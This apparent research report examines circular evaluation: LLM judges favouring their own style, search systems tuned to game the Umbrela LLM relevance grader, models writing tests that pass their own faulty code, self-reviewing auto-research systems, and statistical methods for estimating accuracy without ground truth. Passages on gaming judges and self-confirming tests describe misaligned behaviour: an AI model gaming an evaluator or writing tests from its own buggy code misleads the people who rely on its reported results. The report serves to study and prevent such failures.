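*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges had no information about who had made a selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. The two studies are compatible if judges respond partly to a familiar writing style, because selections contain little style. In that case, companies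 that train models with LLM judges would be rewarding that style along with good answers.

### Search systems that copy the judge

The circularity is more direct when developers build the judge into the system that it grades. Search engines are a good test because people have graded some of the same results as the AI judges. In 2024, organisers at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, used both people and an LLM tool called Umbrela to grade results. The two sets of grades produced similar rankings of the competing systems, and some researchers concluded that the tool could replace human graders.

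Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disagreed. Clarke's team at the University of Waterloo had entered a system designed to exploit automatic grading. It pooled the top results from 15 preliminary searches, had an LLM grade them and put those with the highest grades first. The system ranked 5th on Umbrela's grades and 28th on human grades.

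Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would have happened if every system had sorted its results by Umbrela's grades. Human graders scored the sorted results higher, so the grades were useful for searching, but they became much less useful for evaluation. Among the top 60 systems, Umbrela and the human graders had originally disagreed about which of two systems was better in 8 per cent of pairs. After the sorting they disagreed in 18 per cent, and among the top five systems they disagreed in seven of the ten pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 from Umbrela but only 0.68 to 0.72 from the human graders.

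Once every system puts the highest-graded passages first, none loses marks for the order of its results. Any passage that Umbrela overrates goes to the top and gets full marks there. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because people had graded only 27 of the 301 searches.

A system may be able to game an LLM judge even when the judge grades against a secret list written by people. Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, tested this with software that writes reports from search results. Human assessors listed the facts that each report should contain, and an LLM checked whether they were there. A system could get near-perfect scores if its developers had the list or the judge's instructions. They might not need a leak, because a model can guess some of the list. For a report about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, the researchers' system correctly guessed that the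 assessors would ask how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff.

Having a person approve the LLM's grades doesn't guarantee independence either. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first were more likely to accept it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) therefore recommends that people decide what a good answer must contain and that the model only look for matching statements.

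Evaluators can avoid much of the problem when they know the right answer in advance. At the design company Canva, an LLM invents a document and a query that someone might use to find it again, so each search has one correct result. Canva used this method to test a search system that contained no LLM, then tried promising changes on real users.

### AI-written tests for AI-written code

Programmers test software by giving it an input and comparing the output with an expected result. This is an outside check only if the expected result comes from somewhere other than the code. For example, suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of £100 or more, but a model writes code that gives it only on orders above £100. If the model then writes a test by reading its own code, it may list "no discount" as the expected result for an order of exactly £100, and the faulty code will pass.

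Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's earlier faulty code affects the tests it writes. They had five models write programs for three standard sets of tasks and kept the faulty programs, except those with obvious faults. The models then wrote tests. A test caught a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Models caught about 14 per cent of the faults when they wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and about 25 per cent when they wrote them in a new conversation, seeing only the task description.

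Giving the models both the description and the code was only 1.9 points better than giving them the code alone, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code once they had it. Asking a model to check its tests produced more tests but did not close the gap. In both set-ups, the tests ran nearly every line of code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites* (2026) warns that such coverage, which many programmers would take as a good sign, need not show whether tests will catch a bug. A test can run the faulty line and record its wrong result as correct.

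More capable models may not solve the problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that models that wrote more effective tests from correct code also tended to write more misleading ones from faulty code (correlation 0.90).

Writing the tests first helps and takes little effort, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find, so ordinary bugs should be easier to catch. However, a model that misreads the description when writing the code may misread it again when writing the tests.

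A compiler is more independent than tests the model writes itself, but it checks much less, because a program can compile and run and still give the wrong answer.

### Research systems that review themselves

Some AI systems now carry out whole research projects, from proposing an idea and running experiments to writing a paper and reviewing it. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) audited 21 of them. In 15, all the validation came from within the workflow, through self-review, closely related models or benchmark scores. The other six had partial checks, such as verifying citations or using a different model as a reviewer, but none required independent validation before the work could continue. One of the six, The AI Scientist, produced papers that passed peer review at a conference workshop, but that review came after the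 system had finished.

A loop that keeps whatever improves its score can appear to make progress when it has made none. If a system tries 100 changes to a program, none of which helps, and chance alone moves the score with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of the 100 will appear to improve the score by about 1.25 points. A model reviewing the resulting paper will see a real experiment and a measured gain. Running the chosen version on new test cases would show that the gain was luck.

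The audit examined how the systems work, not whether their findings were true. It is also strict, because it counts benchmark scores as internal. A benchmark with human-written answers can be good evidence when a system first uses it, but it becomes weaker evidence as the system keeps using the scores to select changes.

Wang and colleagues also describe research systems that must pass an outside check before they can continue. Robin, which looks for new treatments, sends its candidate drugs for laboratory tests, and CRISPR-GPT needs an expert's approval at critical points. In a mathematics project, the system's proofs had to pass Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed logical rules. If the model that wrote a proof and a second model that reviewed it both overlooked an invalid step, Lean would still reject the proof. But Lean does not check whether the formal statement is the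 theorem people wanted to prove, and a mathematician also supervised the project.

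## What statistical signs does circular evaluation leave, and what can be learned without ground truth?

Few evaluators have anything as strict as a proof checker. But circular evaluation often leaves signs in the numbers that people can look for without knowing any true answers. Each sign in this table can also have an innocent explanation, so the last column gives a test that helps distinguish that explanation from circularity.

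| Sign | Circular cause | Innocent explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect accuracy on a hard task | The inputs contain the answer, or developers used the test cases to build the model | The task is easier than it looked | See whether a few inputs explain everything, and rerun the whole analysis on random data |
| Much better results in-house than outside | The in-house reference standard depends on the system | The outside cases are different | Ask outside assessors to regrade a random sample of in-house cases |
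| Accuracy falls without late or derived inputs | Those inputs record what staff already suspected | Later information is better information | Compare the fall with that of a model that never used staff's decisions |
| Totals exceed an outside limit | People count one event several times, or nobody checks claims | The limit is too low | Estimate the limit from another source |
| Too many unanimous verdicts | The checkers share errors | Many cases are easy | Find the true answer for a random sample of unanimous verdicts |
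| Confidence rises with no new source | People count repeats as new evidence | Someone analysed the old evidence better | Trace each item to its origin and count each origin once |
| Very few recorded misses | Nobody examines the cases that the system did not flag | The system rarely misses | Check a random sample of unflagged cases |

Some of these tests need true answers for only a sample of cases, and others need none. With better figures for North Vietnam's imports, for example, analysts could have tested American claims about trucks destroyed in Laos without counting wrecks.

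A gap between in-house and outside results is hard to interpret because the patients and the reference standard usually both change. Suppose diagnostic software is 95 per cent accurate at the hospital that built it, where doctors see its output before they write the reference diagnosis. At a second hospital, where specialists diagnose patients without it, it is 80 per cent accurate. If the specialists rediagnose a random sample of the first hospital's cases, also without seeing the software's output, and its accuracy there drops to about 80 per cent, the first hospital's standard was inflating the score. If its accuracy stays at 95 per cent, the patients or the equipment probably explain the gap.

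Unanimous verdicts can be common even when checkers' errors are independent. If five checkers are each right on 80 per cent of equally hard cases, and their errors are independent, all five will be right on 33 per cent. Suppose instead that every checker gets the easier half of the cases right and 60 per cent of the rest, with independent errors on those harder cases. Each checker is still right on 80 per cent overall, but all five are right on 54 per cent. Fewer than 1 in 100 of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with 9 in 100 in the nine-judge study.

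A circular evaluation can also leave no sign. Few people would have questioned the tax office software's inflated precision of 80 per cent.

### When the inputs contain the answer

Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, describe a circularity test that needs only a system's inputs and predictions, not its code or training data. It relies on a simple type of model, called a generalized additive model, that gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

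prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

An additive model of house prices, for instance, might add one amount for floor area and subtract another for distance from the nearest station. Anyone can plot the curves and see what each input contributes. The test has four steps:

1. Collect the system's predictions for a set of cases, together with the inputs. To test a dataset instead of a system, use the dataset's labels in place of the predictions.
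2. Fit an additive model to every combination of inputs, and measure how closely each one reproduces the predictions.
3. Choose the simplest model that reproduces them almost perfectly.
4. Add the other inputs to that model and look at their curves. If the curves are flat at zero, these inputs contribute nothing.

The measure in the second step is D². For ordinary numerical scores it is

D² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

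where y is the system's prediction, ŷ is the additive model's version of it, and ȳ is the average prediction. A D² of 0 means the additive model does no better than always giving the average, and 100 per cent means it reproduces every prediction exactly.

The fourth step distinguishes inputs that define the answer from inputs that only predict it well. If a bank's software relies heavily on income but also uses debt, the curve for debt will keep its shape when income is in the model. If the software's answer is a rule based only on income, the curve for debt will go flat, even though people with low incomes often have more debt.

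Five inputs have 31 possible combinations, but 45 inputs have about 35 trillion. For their medical data, Hagmann and Riezler therefore tested only the inputs most closely correlated with the result.

### Patents and livers

Hagmann and Riezler tried the method on data for patent search, in which software looks for earlier patents that are relevant to a new application. Researchers often use citations to decide which patents count as relevant. In this dataset, an earlier patent scored 3 if it covered the same invention in another country, 2 if a patent examiner had cited it, 1 if the applicant had cited it, and 0 otherwise. The inputs included all three facts and two measures of text similarity.

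Their medical data came from 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. The liver score runs from 0 to 4 and depends only on the level of bilirubin, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the liver is failing. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler, 2023) later added a test of the Sepsis-3 definition. The table shows how well additive models reproduced the labels in each dataset.

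| Label | Inputs that the test identified | D² without them | D² with them |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Patent relevance | Three types of link between patents | 62% | 100% |
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

In each case, the other inputs' curves went flat once the identified inputs were in the model. The kidney result is below 100 per cent because the score is the higher of two numbers, and a sum of curves cannot reproduce that rule exactly.

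The test also worked on neural networks trained on these data. A patent network that used the citation data had an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 100 per cent. When the researchers set the citation data to zero in the test cases, the score fell to 0. A network trained without those data scored 75.9 per cent, so the text alone was quite informative, but the first network had learned not to rely on it. An examiner could not have used the first network properly, because it depended partly on citations that the examiner had yet to make.

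The liver network was 98.1 per cent accurate, and bilirubin alone accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its predictions. In the later study, a similar network was 97 per cent accurate. Without bilirubin in the test data, it predicted a score of 0 almost every time and was right 76.3 per cent of the time, roughly the share of patient readings that were 0. A network trained without bilirubin was 76 per cent accurate, so it was also no more accurate than always predicting 0.

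Bilirubin is a legitimate measurement in liver patients, but Hagmann and colleagues explain that the researchers created a problem by using it both as an input and to set the label. A hospital that always measures bilirubin could get the same score by looking up the value in a table. If the measurement were missing, the software would fail just when it might have been useful.

The circularity test can miss part of a definition. With Sepsis-3, it identified the suspected infection but not the organ failure. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, all but 522 also met the organ-failure threshold, so the organ-failure criterion made almost no difference in these data. The test also cannot detect circularity that lies outside the inputs, such as when a doctor changes a diagnosis after seeing the software's alert. And it can give a false positive when an exact relationship is real, such as the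 one between a meter reading and an electricity bill. A positive result is therefore a reason to find out how the labels were produced.

One remedy is to take the labels from another source. Doctors in Mannheim recorded each day whether they thought a patient had sepsis. Their judgements agreed only weakly with the automatic Sepsis-3 labels, with a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A system could therefore match one closely and the other poorly, though the kappa does not show whether the doctors or the labels were right more often. The doctors also knew the official definitions, so their judgements were not fully independent of them.

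Another option is to forecast a patient's future measurements and apply the definition to the forecasts, but this can also be circular. If nobody measures bilirubin on Tuesday and the hospital's database fills the gap with Monday's value, software can "forecast" Tuesday's value perfectly by copying Monday's.

### Choosing and testing with the same data

Near-perfect accuracy can also appear when the inputs contain no information. Suppose a hospital has records of ten patients and 1,024 meaningless yes-or-no inputs, each with an even chance of matching any patient's outcome. On average, one input will match all ten. If an analyst picks that input and then tests it on the last five patients, it will be right every time. If the analyst had chosen using only the first five patients, about 32 inputs would have looked perfect, and each would have been right on half of the last five on average.

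Setting five patients aside for testing does not help if the analyst has already used them to choose the input. Neuroscientists call this reuse of data double dipping. It is a particular danger in functional MRI, which tracks brain activity in around 100,000 small volumes called voxels. Researchers often select the voxels that respond to something and then analyse only those.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals had published in 2008. It found double dipping in 57, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. It did not conclude that the main findings of all 57 were wrong, because some papers' conclusions did not depend on the faulty analysis and the distortion may often have been small.

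Circular evaluation can also inflate accuracy by a large amount. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the data, then split the data into training and test sets. From the activity in those voxels, they could apparently tell both the type of object and the type of judgement more than 90 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

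They then put random numbers through the same analysis and got equivalent results. When they selected voxels using only separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the type of judgement also fell to chance, so that finding had come from double dipping. Accuracy for the type of object was still about 75 per cent, so that effect was real, but double dipping had exaggerated it.

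Selecting voxels can distort results even when the selection finds the right part of the brain. In a set of simulations, a region responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. The researchers selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The test reported a difference between A and B in 20 of 100 simulations, when it should have done so in about 5. Voxels were more likely to be selected if random noise had raised their response to A, so the response to A looked stronger than the response to B.

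Sorting cases can cause the same problem. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes a researcher who groups neurons by how active they were before a treatment, after which the least active ones appear to become more active. A hospital could make this mistake by flagging the patients with the highest blood pressure today and crediting its software when their average is lower next week. Some of today's high readings were temporary, so the average would probably have fallen without the software.

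Rerunning an analysis on random data is an easy way to check for double dipping, provided that the rerun includes every step at which someone made a choice. This check would not have caught the bilirubin problem, in which the liver network rediscovered a rule that doctors already knew. Random labels do not follow the bilirubin thresholds, so the network's accuracy would have fallen to chance and the analysis would have passed. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023) draws a similar distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of existing knowledge.

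### Why agreement cannot reveal accuracy

Often there is no trustworthy reference. Walter and Irwig (1988) noted that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined gold standard. Researchers without one often report how well two checkers agree instead.

Suppose two checkers each answer yes or no in 10,000 cases, half of which are truly yes. Each checker is equally accurate on the yes and no cases. They agree on 9,050 cases, or 90.5 per cent:

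| | Second checker: yes | Second checker: no |
|---|---:|---:|
| First checker: yes | 4,525 | 475 |
| First checker: no | 475 | 4,525 |

Two very different pairs of checkers would produce exactly this table:

| | Accurate pair | Inaccurate pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of each checker | 95% | 70% |
| Both right | 9,025 | 6,525 |
| Only the first right | 475 | 475 |
| Only the second right | 475 | 475 |
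| Both wrong | 25 | 2,525 |

The accurate pair make independent errors, so they are both wrong on 0.25 per cent of cases (0.05 × 0.05). The inaccurate pair are both wrong on 25.25 per cent of cases, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.77. Kappa cannot distinguish the pairs, because it is 0.81 for both. Collecting a million cases would not distinguish them either, because the proportions in the observed table would stay the same.

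The inaccurate pair need not be careless. Both might look up the answer in a file that is right about 72 per cent of the time, and each might misread it 5 per cent of the time. They would nearly always agree, as the target sheet and the database did in the Belgrade case, because they rely on the same file.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. One of the checkers must be wrong in each of the 950 cases where they differ, so their average accuracy can be at most 95.25 per cent, though it could be as low as 4.75 per cent. The consistency floor for AI models works similarly.

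### What three checkers can reveal

If the checkers' errors are independent, their agreement does reveal their accuracy. Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they have accuracies a and b, and each is equally accurate on yes and no cases, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

One pair of checkers gives one equation with two unknowns, but three checkers form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose A and B agree on 74 per cent of cases, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so A is 90 per cent accurate. The same method gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C. Accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 per cent also fit the equations, so choosing the higher set requires assuming that the checkers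 are better than chance.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a much more general version of this problem. Their method allows any number of categories, so it can estimate, for example, how often a particular doctor records a moderate illness as severe. It starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each checker's error rates. It then uses those error rates to estimate the probability of each possible answer in every case. It repeats both steps with the updated probabilities until the estimates stabilize.

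The result can differ from the majority answer. Suppose A's estimated accuracy is currently 90 per cent, B's and C's are each 70 per cent, and half of all cases are yes. If A answers yes in one case and B and C answer no, the odds of yes are 0.9/0.1 × (0.3/0.7)², or about 1.65 to 1, a probability of 62 per cent. The next round counts this case as 62 per cent of a correct answer for A and 38 per cent of a wrong one.

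All of this assumes that errors are independent given the true answer (conditional independence). If C simply copies B, the estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose A is 90 per cent accurate and B is 70 per cent accurate. A agrees with each of the others on 66 per cent of cases, while B and C always agree. The three equations then give 100 per cent accuracy for B and C, and 66 per cent for A. This ranks the best checker as the worst, and because the equations fit the data perfectly, the mistake can't be detected from the agreement rates.

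Difficult cases can also lead independent people to make the same mistakes. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) argue in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that Dawid and Skene's model misses patterns in real rating data. They add effects for each item's difficulty and for guessing, which allows for hard cases on which everyone is unsure. But if everyone is confidently wrong about the same case, their ratings will look just like agreement on an easy one.

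### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate error rates without ground truth using only two tests. When everyone in one population takes both tests, the results form a table like the one for the two checkers. With the total fixed, the table has three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the share of people with the disease, and each test's false-positive and false-negative rates. If each test has the same error rates in a second population, that population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own disease rate, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns.

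The method needs the disease to be more common in one population than in the other. It also needs conditional independence, which Hui and Walter thought reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test.

Their own example was less ideal. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 people from a sanatorium study. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 71.7 per cent of the second had the disease.

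| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimated false-positive rate | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Estimated false-negative rate | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| False-negative rate in 362 patients with a positive culture | 3.0% | 3.3% |

Both tests might miss someone whose skin does not react, and such shared misses would have made the estimated false-negative rates too low. But the estimates were close to the rates in 362 patients whose disease a laboratory culture had confirmed, which is good evidence that the estimates are about right. The comparison doesn't test the false-positive rates, because all of these patients had the disease.

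With six numbers and six unknowns, the model can fit perfectly even when its assumptions are false. Suppose the inaccurate pair of checkers, who share a file, also judge 10,000 cases from a second city where only 10 per cent are truly yes. They both say yes in 2,925 cases, both say no in 6,125, and disagree in 950. Hui and Walter's method would again put each checker's accuracy at 95 per cent, when the true figure is 70. It would also estimate that 32 per cent of the second city's cases are yes, and its estimates would reproduce both cities' tables exactly.

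The 95 per cent correctly measures how well the checkers read the file, but it is a mistake to treat the file as the truth. Someone who knew from another source that only about 10 per cent of the second city's cases were yes could spot the problem, because the estimate of 32 per cent would be too high.

### When the tests share errors

Later methods allow for shared errors in several ways. Some add a covariance term for a chosen pair of tests. Others give each patient a hidden trait, such as disease severity, that makes all the tests more or less likely to detect the disease. Log-linear models add an interaction between pairs of tests among the sick, the healthy or both.

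The results of four tests in one population are not enough to estimate the errors that every pair of tests might share. The results have 16 possible combinations, which provide 15 independent numbers. A model with independent errors has nine unknowns. Allowing every pair of tests to share errors, among both the sick and the healthy, adds 12 more, making 21. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) point out in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that such a model has no unique solution. Researchers therefore have to assume that some tests don't share errors, or take estimates of some unknowns from other sources.

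A common way to identify which tests share errors is to fit a model that assumes none do, then see which pair it fits badly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this on 504,000 simulated datasets. Each had four tests, and tests 1 and 2 shared errors among people with the disease. No other pair shared errors. The model typically overstated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by about nine percentage points. The most sensitive statistical check for shared errors flagged the correct pair in 12.1 per cent of datasets and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 64.9 per cent. In datasets of 5,000 people, it flagged tests 3 and 4 in 80 per cent.

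One of their examples shows why. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90 per cent, and independent tests of that quality would agree on 82 per cent of people. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87 per cent because they shared errors. The independent model fitted this by overestimating their accuracy, which raised its prediction for the pair to 86 per cent. The adjustments lowered its prediction for tests 3 and 4 to 79 per cent, below the actual 82, so tests 3 and 4 seemed to be the ones with the problem.

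The choice of assumption can matter in practice. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, reanalysed results from 320 patients in Thailand who had a fever and might have had melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Each patient had a culture and four antibody tests. All five were positive in 69 patients, but the independent model predicted only 49, which suggests that the antibody tests shared errors. The estimated sensitivity of culture depended on who the researchers thought was affected:

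| Where the antibody tests share errors | Estimated sensitivity of culture |
|---|---:|
| Nowhere | 61% |
| Among infected patients | 60% |
| Among uninfected patients | 74% |
| Among both | 67% |

The model with shared errors in both groups fitted best, but this is only a weak reason to prefer 67 per cent, because models with different kinds of dependence can fit almost equally well. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for evaluating schistosomiasis tests, reports that such models can give substantially different estimates of accuracy and still be very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

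Wrongly assuming that tests make independent errors may be less harmful than treating an imperfect reference test as perfect. In simulations by Keddie and colleagues, models that assumed independent errors gave somewhat biased results when the errors were shared. Treating culture as perfect was much worse and understated the antibody tests' specificity by 10 to 20 percentage points.

The newest methods still depend on knowing which tests share errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that log-linear models given the correct pairs of tests did much better than models that assumed independence, though their performance varied. When the researchers instead included every pair and used a statistical technique to shrink unimportant effects towards zero, the results were reasonable if the tests shared errors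 in only one group, such as the sick. With more complex patterns, the calculations often failed to converge. Knowledge of how the tests work can help identify which ones share errors when the data can't. For example, two HIV tests that look for antibodies to related proteins are likely to share errors, whatever the statistical diagnostics show.

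## What makes a source of truth independent, and how much of it is needed?

Statistics alone cannot show whether checkers share errors, so someone has to find the true answer for at least some cases. The result is only as reliable as the method used to find those answers.

Suppose a city's software uses complaints and past inspections to predict which restaurants have hygiene problems. A check on its predictions is independent if it passes four tests:

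1. **Different data.** An inspector visits the kitchen instead of rereading the complaints that the software used.
2. **Selection that ignores the output.** The city draws restaurants by lot, so inspectors also visit some that the software rated as clean.
3. **Checkers who do not see the output.** The inspector does not know the restaurant's score.
4. **Errors with different causes.** If the software learned from inspectors who never look in the cold store, another visit by the same inspectors will miss the same problems, even if it is random and blind.

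Hiring another organisation does not guarantee that a source passes any of these four tests. A consultancy that rereads the same complaints about the highest-scoring restaurants fails the first two and may fail the others, and a second AI model can fail in the same way. The city's own inspector could pass all four.

*Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (Vasquez, 2026) measured how much a model's score can depend on the source of the test labels. The models were trained on existing labels from a US Department of Energy archive to assign subjects to its records. For broad subjects, their F1 score was up to about 0.64 when tested against more of the archive's labels, but about 0.37 when tested against 1,000 randomly chosen records that Vasquez had reviewed by hand. For narrow subjects, it fell from 0.54 to 0.03, but the second test also used a stricter scoring method. Only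 one person reviewed the records, so part of the fall may reflect that person's judgement.

Vasquez also reports a score of about 0.95 for broad subjects on expert-labeled biomedical articles, and treats it as a reliable estimate of what models can do. The estimate is less certain than that because the training and test labels came from the same indexing system, so the test would not reveal consistent mistakes by the indexers.

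Four common designs pass most of the tests, but each has a different weakness:

| Design | Where the true answer comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Experts investigate cases drawn by chance | The experts can miss things |
| Silent trial | Events unfold while nobody sees the predictions | It does not show whether using the system helps |
| Later outcomes | Someone else records what happened | The answer can take years |
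| Physical observation | Instruments measure the result | Instruments cover only some places |

### Random tax audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, normally tries to audit returns that are likely to contain errors. It cannot learn from those audits how many errors its selection methods miss, so its National Research Program also audits a random sample. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the IRS uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and to update the models it uses to choose returns for ordinary audits.

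TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), from the inspector general who oversees the IRS, describes how the IRS selects tax returns at random for the program. The IRS sorts returns into 88 groups by features such as income. It then assigns each return a random number between 0 and 1, and selects it if the number is no higher than the group's sampling rate. For 2017 returns, the chance of selection ranged from 1 in 58,692 to 1 in 138, and was higher for people with high incomes.

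Random selection also needs protection from interference. After a news report questioned whether the draw was random, TIGTA examined the programs and found nothing that would force the selection of a particular person. A contractor reran them with the recorded seeds, the starting numbers that determine each random sequence, and got the same returns. But after the original draw, the IRS had cut each year's sample from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000 without first recording the new seeds. Someone could have tried different seeds until a chosen taxpayer stayed in the sample. TIGTA found no misconduct, and recording the seeds in advance would have removed the doubt.

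Researchers can also use random audits to study the selection rule itself. Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* describes a study of why the IRS audited Black taxpayers at a different rate from others. The researchers used random audits to build their model of who was likely to owe tax, because ordinary audits reflected the selections made by the algorithms they were studying. By contrast, GAO found that the IRS had judged a pilot of automated audit selection by the revenue from the audits it carried out, a figure that does not show whether other returns had larger errors.

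The IRS now also uses AI models to help choose its research sample. For 2021 returns, it drew 1,500 at random from groups that the models had helped define, and picked another 2,500 because they seemed likely to produce large tax changes. The random sample can still provide an independent check if analysts weight each return by its chance of selection, but the other 2,500 returns cannot do so alone because they leave out returns that the models wrongly classified as safe.

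### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system makes predictions about real cases as they arrive, but nobody who could act on the predictions sees them. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) ran 12 models this way at Stanford's hospitals for five weeks. Whenever a clinician ordered certain blood tests, the models predicted whether each result would be abnormal. The laboratory then reported the actual results without knowing the predictions.

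All 12 models did worse than they had on past records, and their average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.74. The smallest drop, for calcium, was from 0.80 to 0.79 and could be due to chance, but the score for sodium fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Corbin and colleagues suggest that patients or practice had changed, that the live system had recorded some information differently, and that some data in the archive had not been available at the moment of prediction. A test on past records can easily miss the last problem, because data added later look as if they had been there all along.

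The cloud computing cost less than $300, although the hospital also needed engineers and data scientists. The trial could not show how the models would perform on patients whose doctors did not order a test, or whether the predictions would improve care. Measuring the effect on care requires a trial that withholds the predictions from some clinicians or patients.

The test results used to check the models would also become less complete once the models were in use. The models were meant to discourage tests with predictable results, so the cases they predicted most confidently would often have no result to check the prediction against.

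### Cancers found between screenings

A breast-screening programme can count the cancers it finds, but counting those it missed requires later information. Researchers use interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used them to evaluate AI in MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women. The trial randomly assigned women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI helped detect cancers and determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan.

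| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20 per cent limit set in advance, but not that it reduced interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as a 12 per cent reduction.

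The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity depends partly on how many cancers the screening itself finds. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 75 more cancers at screening with AI, while only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused symptoms, in which case higher sensitivity would overstate the benefit. The interval-cancer rate avoids this problem because it leaves out cancers found at screening. It is still an imperfect count of misses because some interval cancers are new ones that developed after screening, as Science Media Centre Spain notes. Randomisation helps because new cancers should be about equally common in both groups.

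### Weather stations

A weather centre can score a forecast against thermometer readings or against its "analysis", a map of the atmosphere that covers every square of a grid. The centre makes this map by blending measurements with a short forecast from its own model, which fills in the gaps where measurements are missing.

Suppose a weather model makes a mountain valley 2 degrees too cold. The valley's only station reads 10°C and the model's short forecast is 8°C. The centre combines the two into an analysis, giving the forecast three-quarters of the weight, and gets 8.5°C. If yesterday's forecast was also 8°C, its error is half a degree against the analysis but 2 degrees against the station. An AI model trained on years of these analyses would learn to make the valley too cold and would still score well against them.

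Station readings are an imperfect check on a weather model because a thermometer measures one spot, while a grid square may cover many square kilometres, and there are few stations at sea. Validation can also become circular again if a forecasting centre assumes that a thermometer is broken whenever it disagrees strongly with the model, because the readings it discards may be the ones that show the model's worst errors. The centre can instead compare its model with another centre's analysis, but this is only partly independent because it uses many of the same measurements.

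### How many cases are enough?

If the cases are a random sample, the number needed to estimate an error rate p to within a margin m is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent confidence. For an error rate near 10 per cent and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 384. The total number of cases hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so a check of 384 cases is about as informative for a system that handles ten million cases as for one that handles 50,000.

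A system can make errors even if a check finds none. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, 300 random cases would all be correct about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). After an error-free check of 300 random cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1 per cent, or 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases checked.

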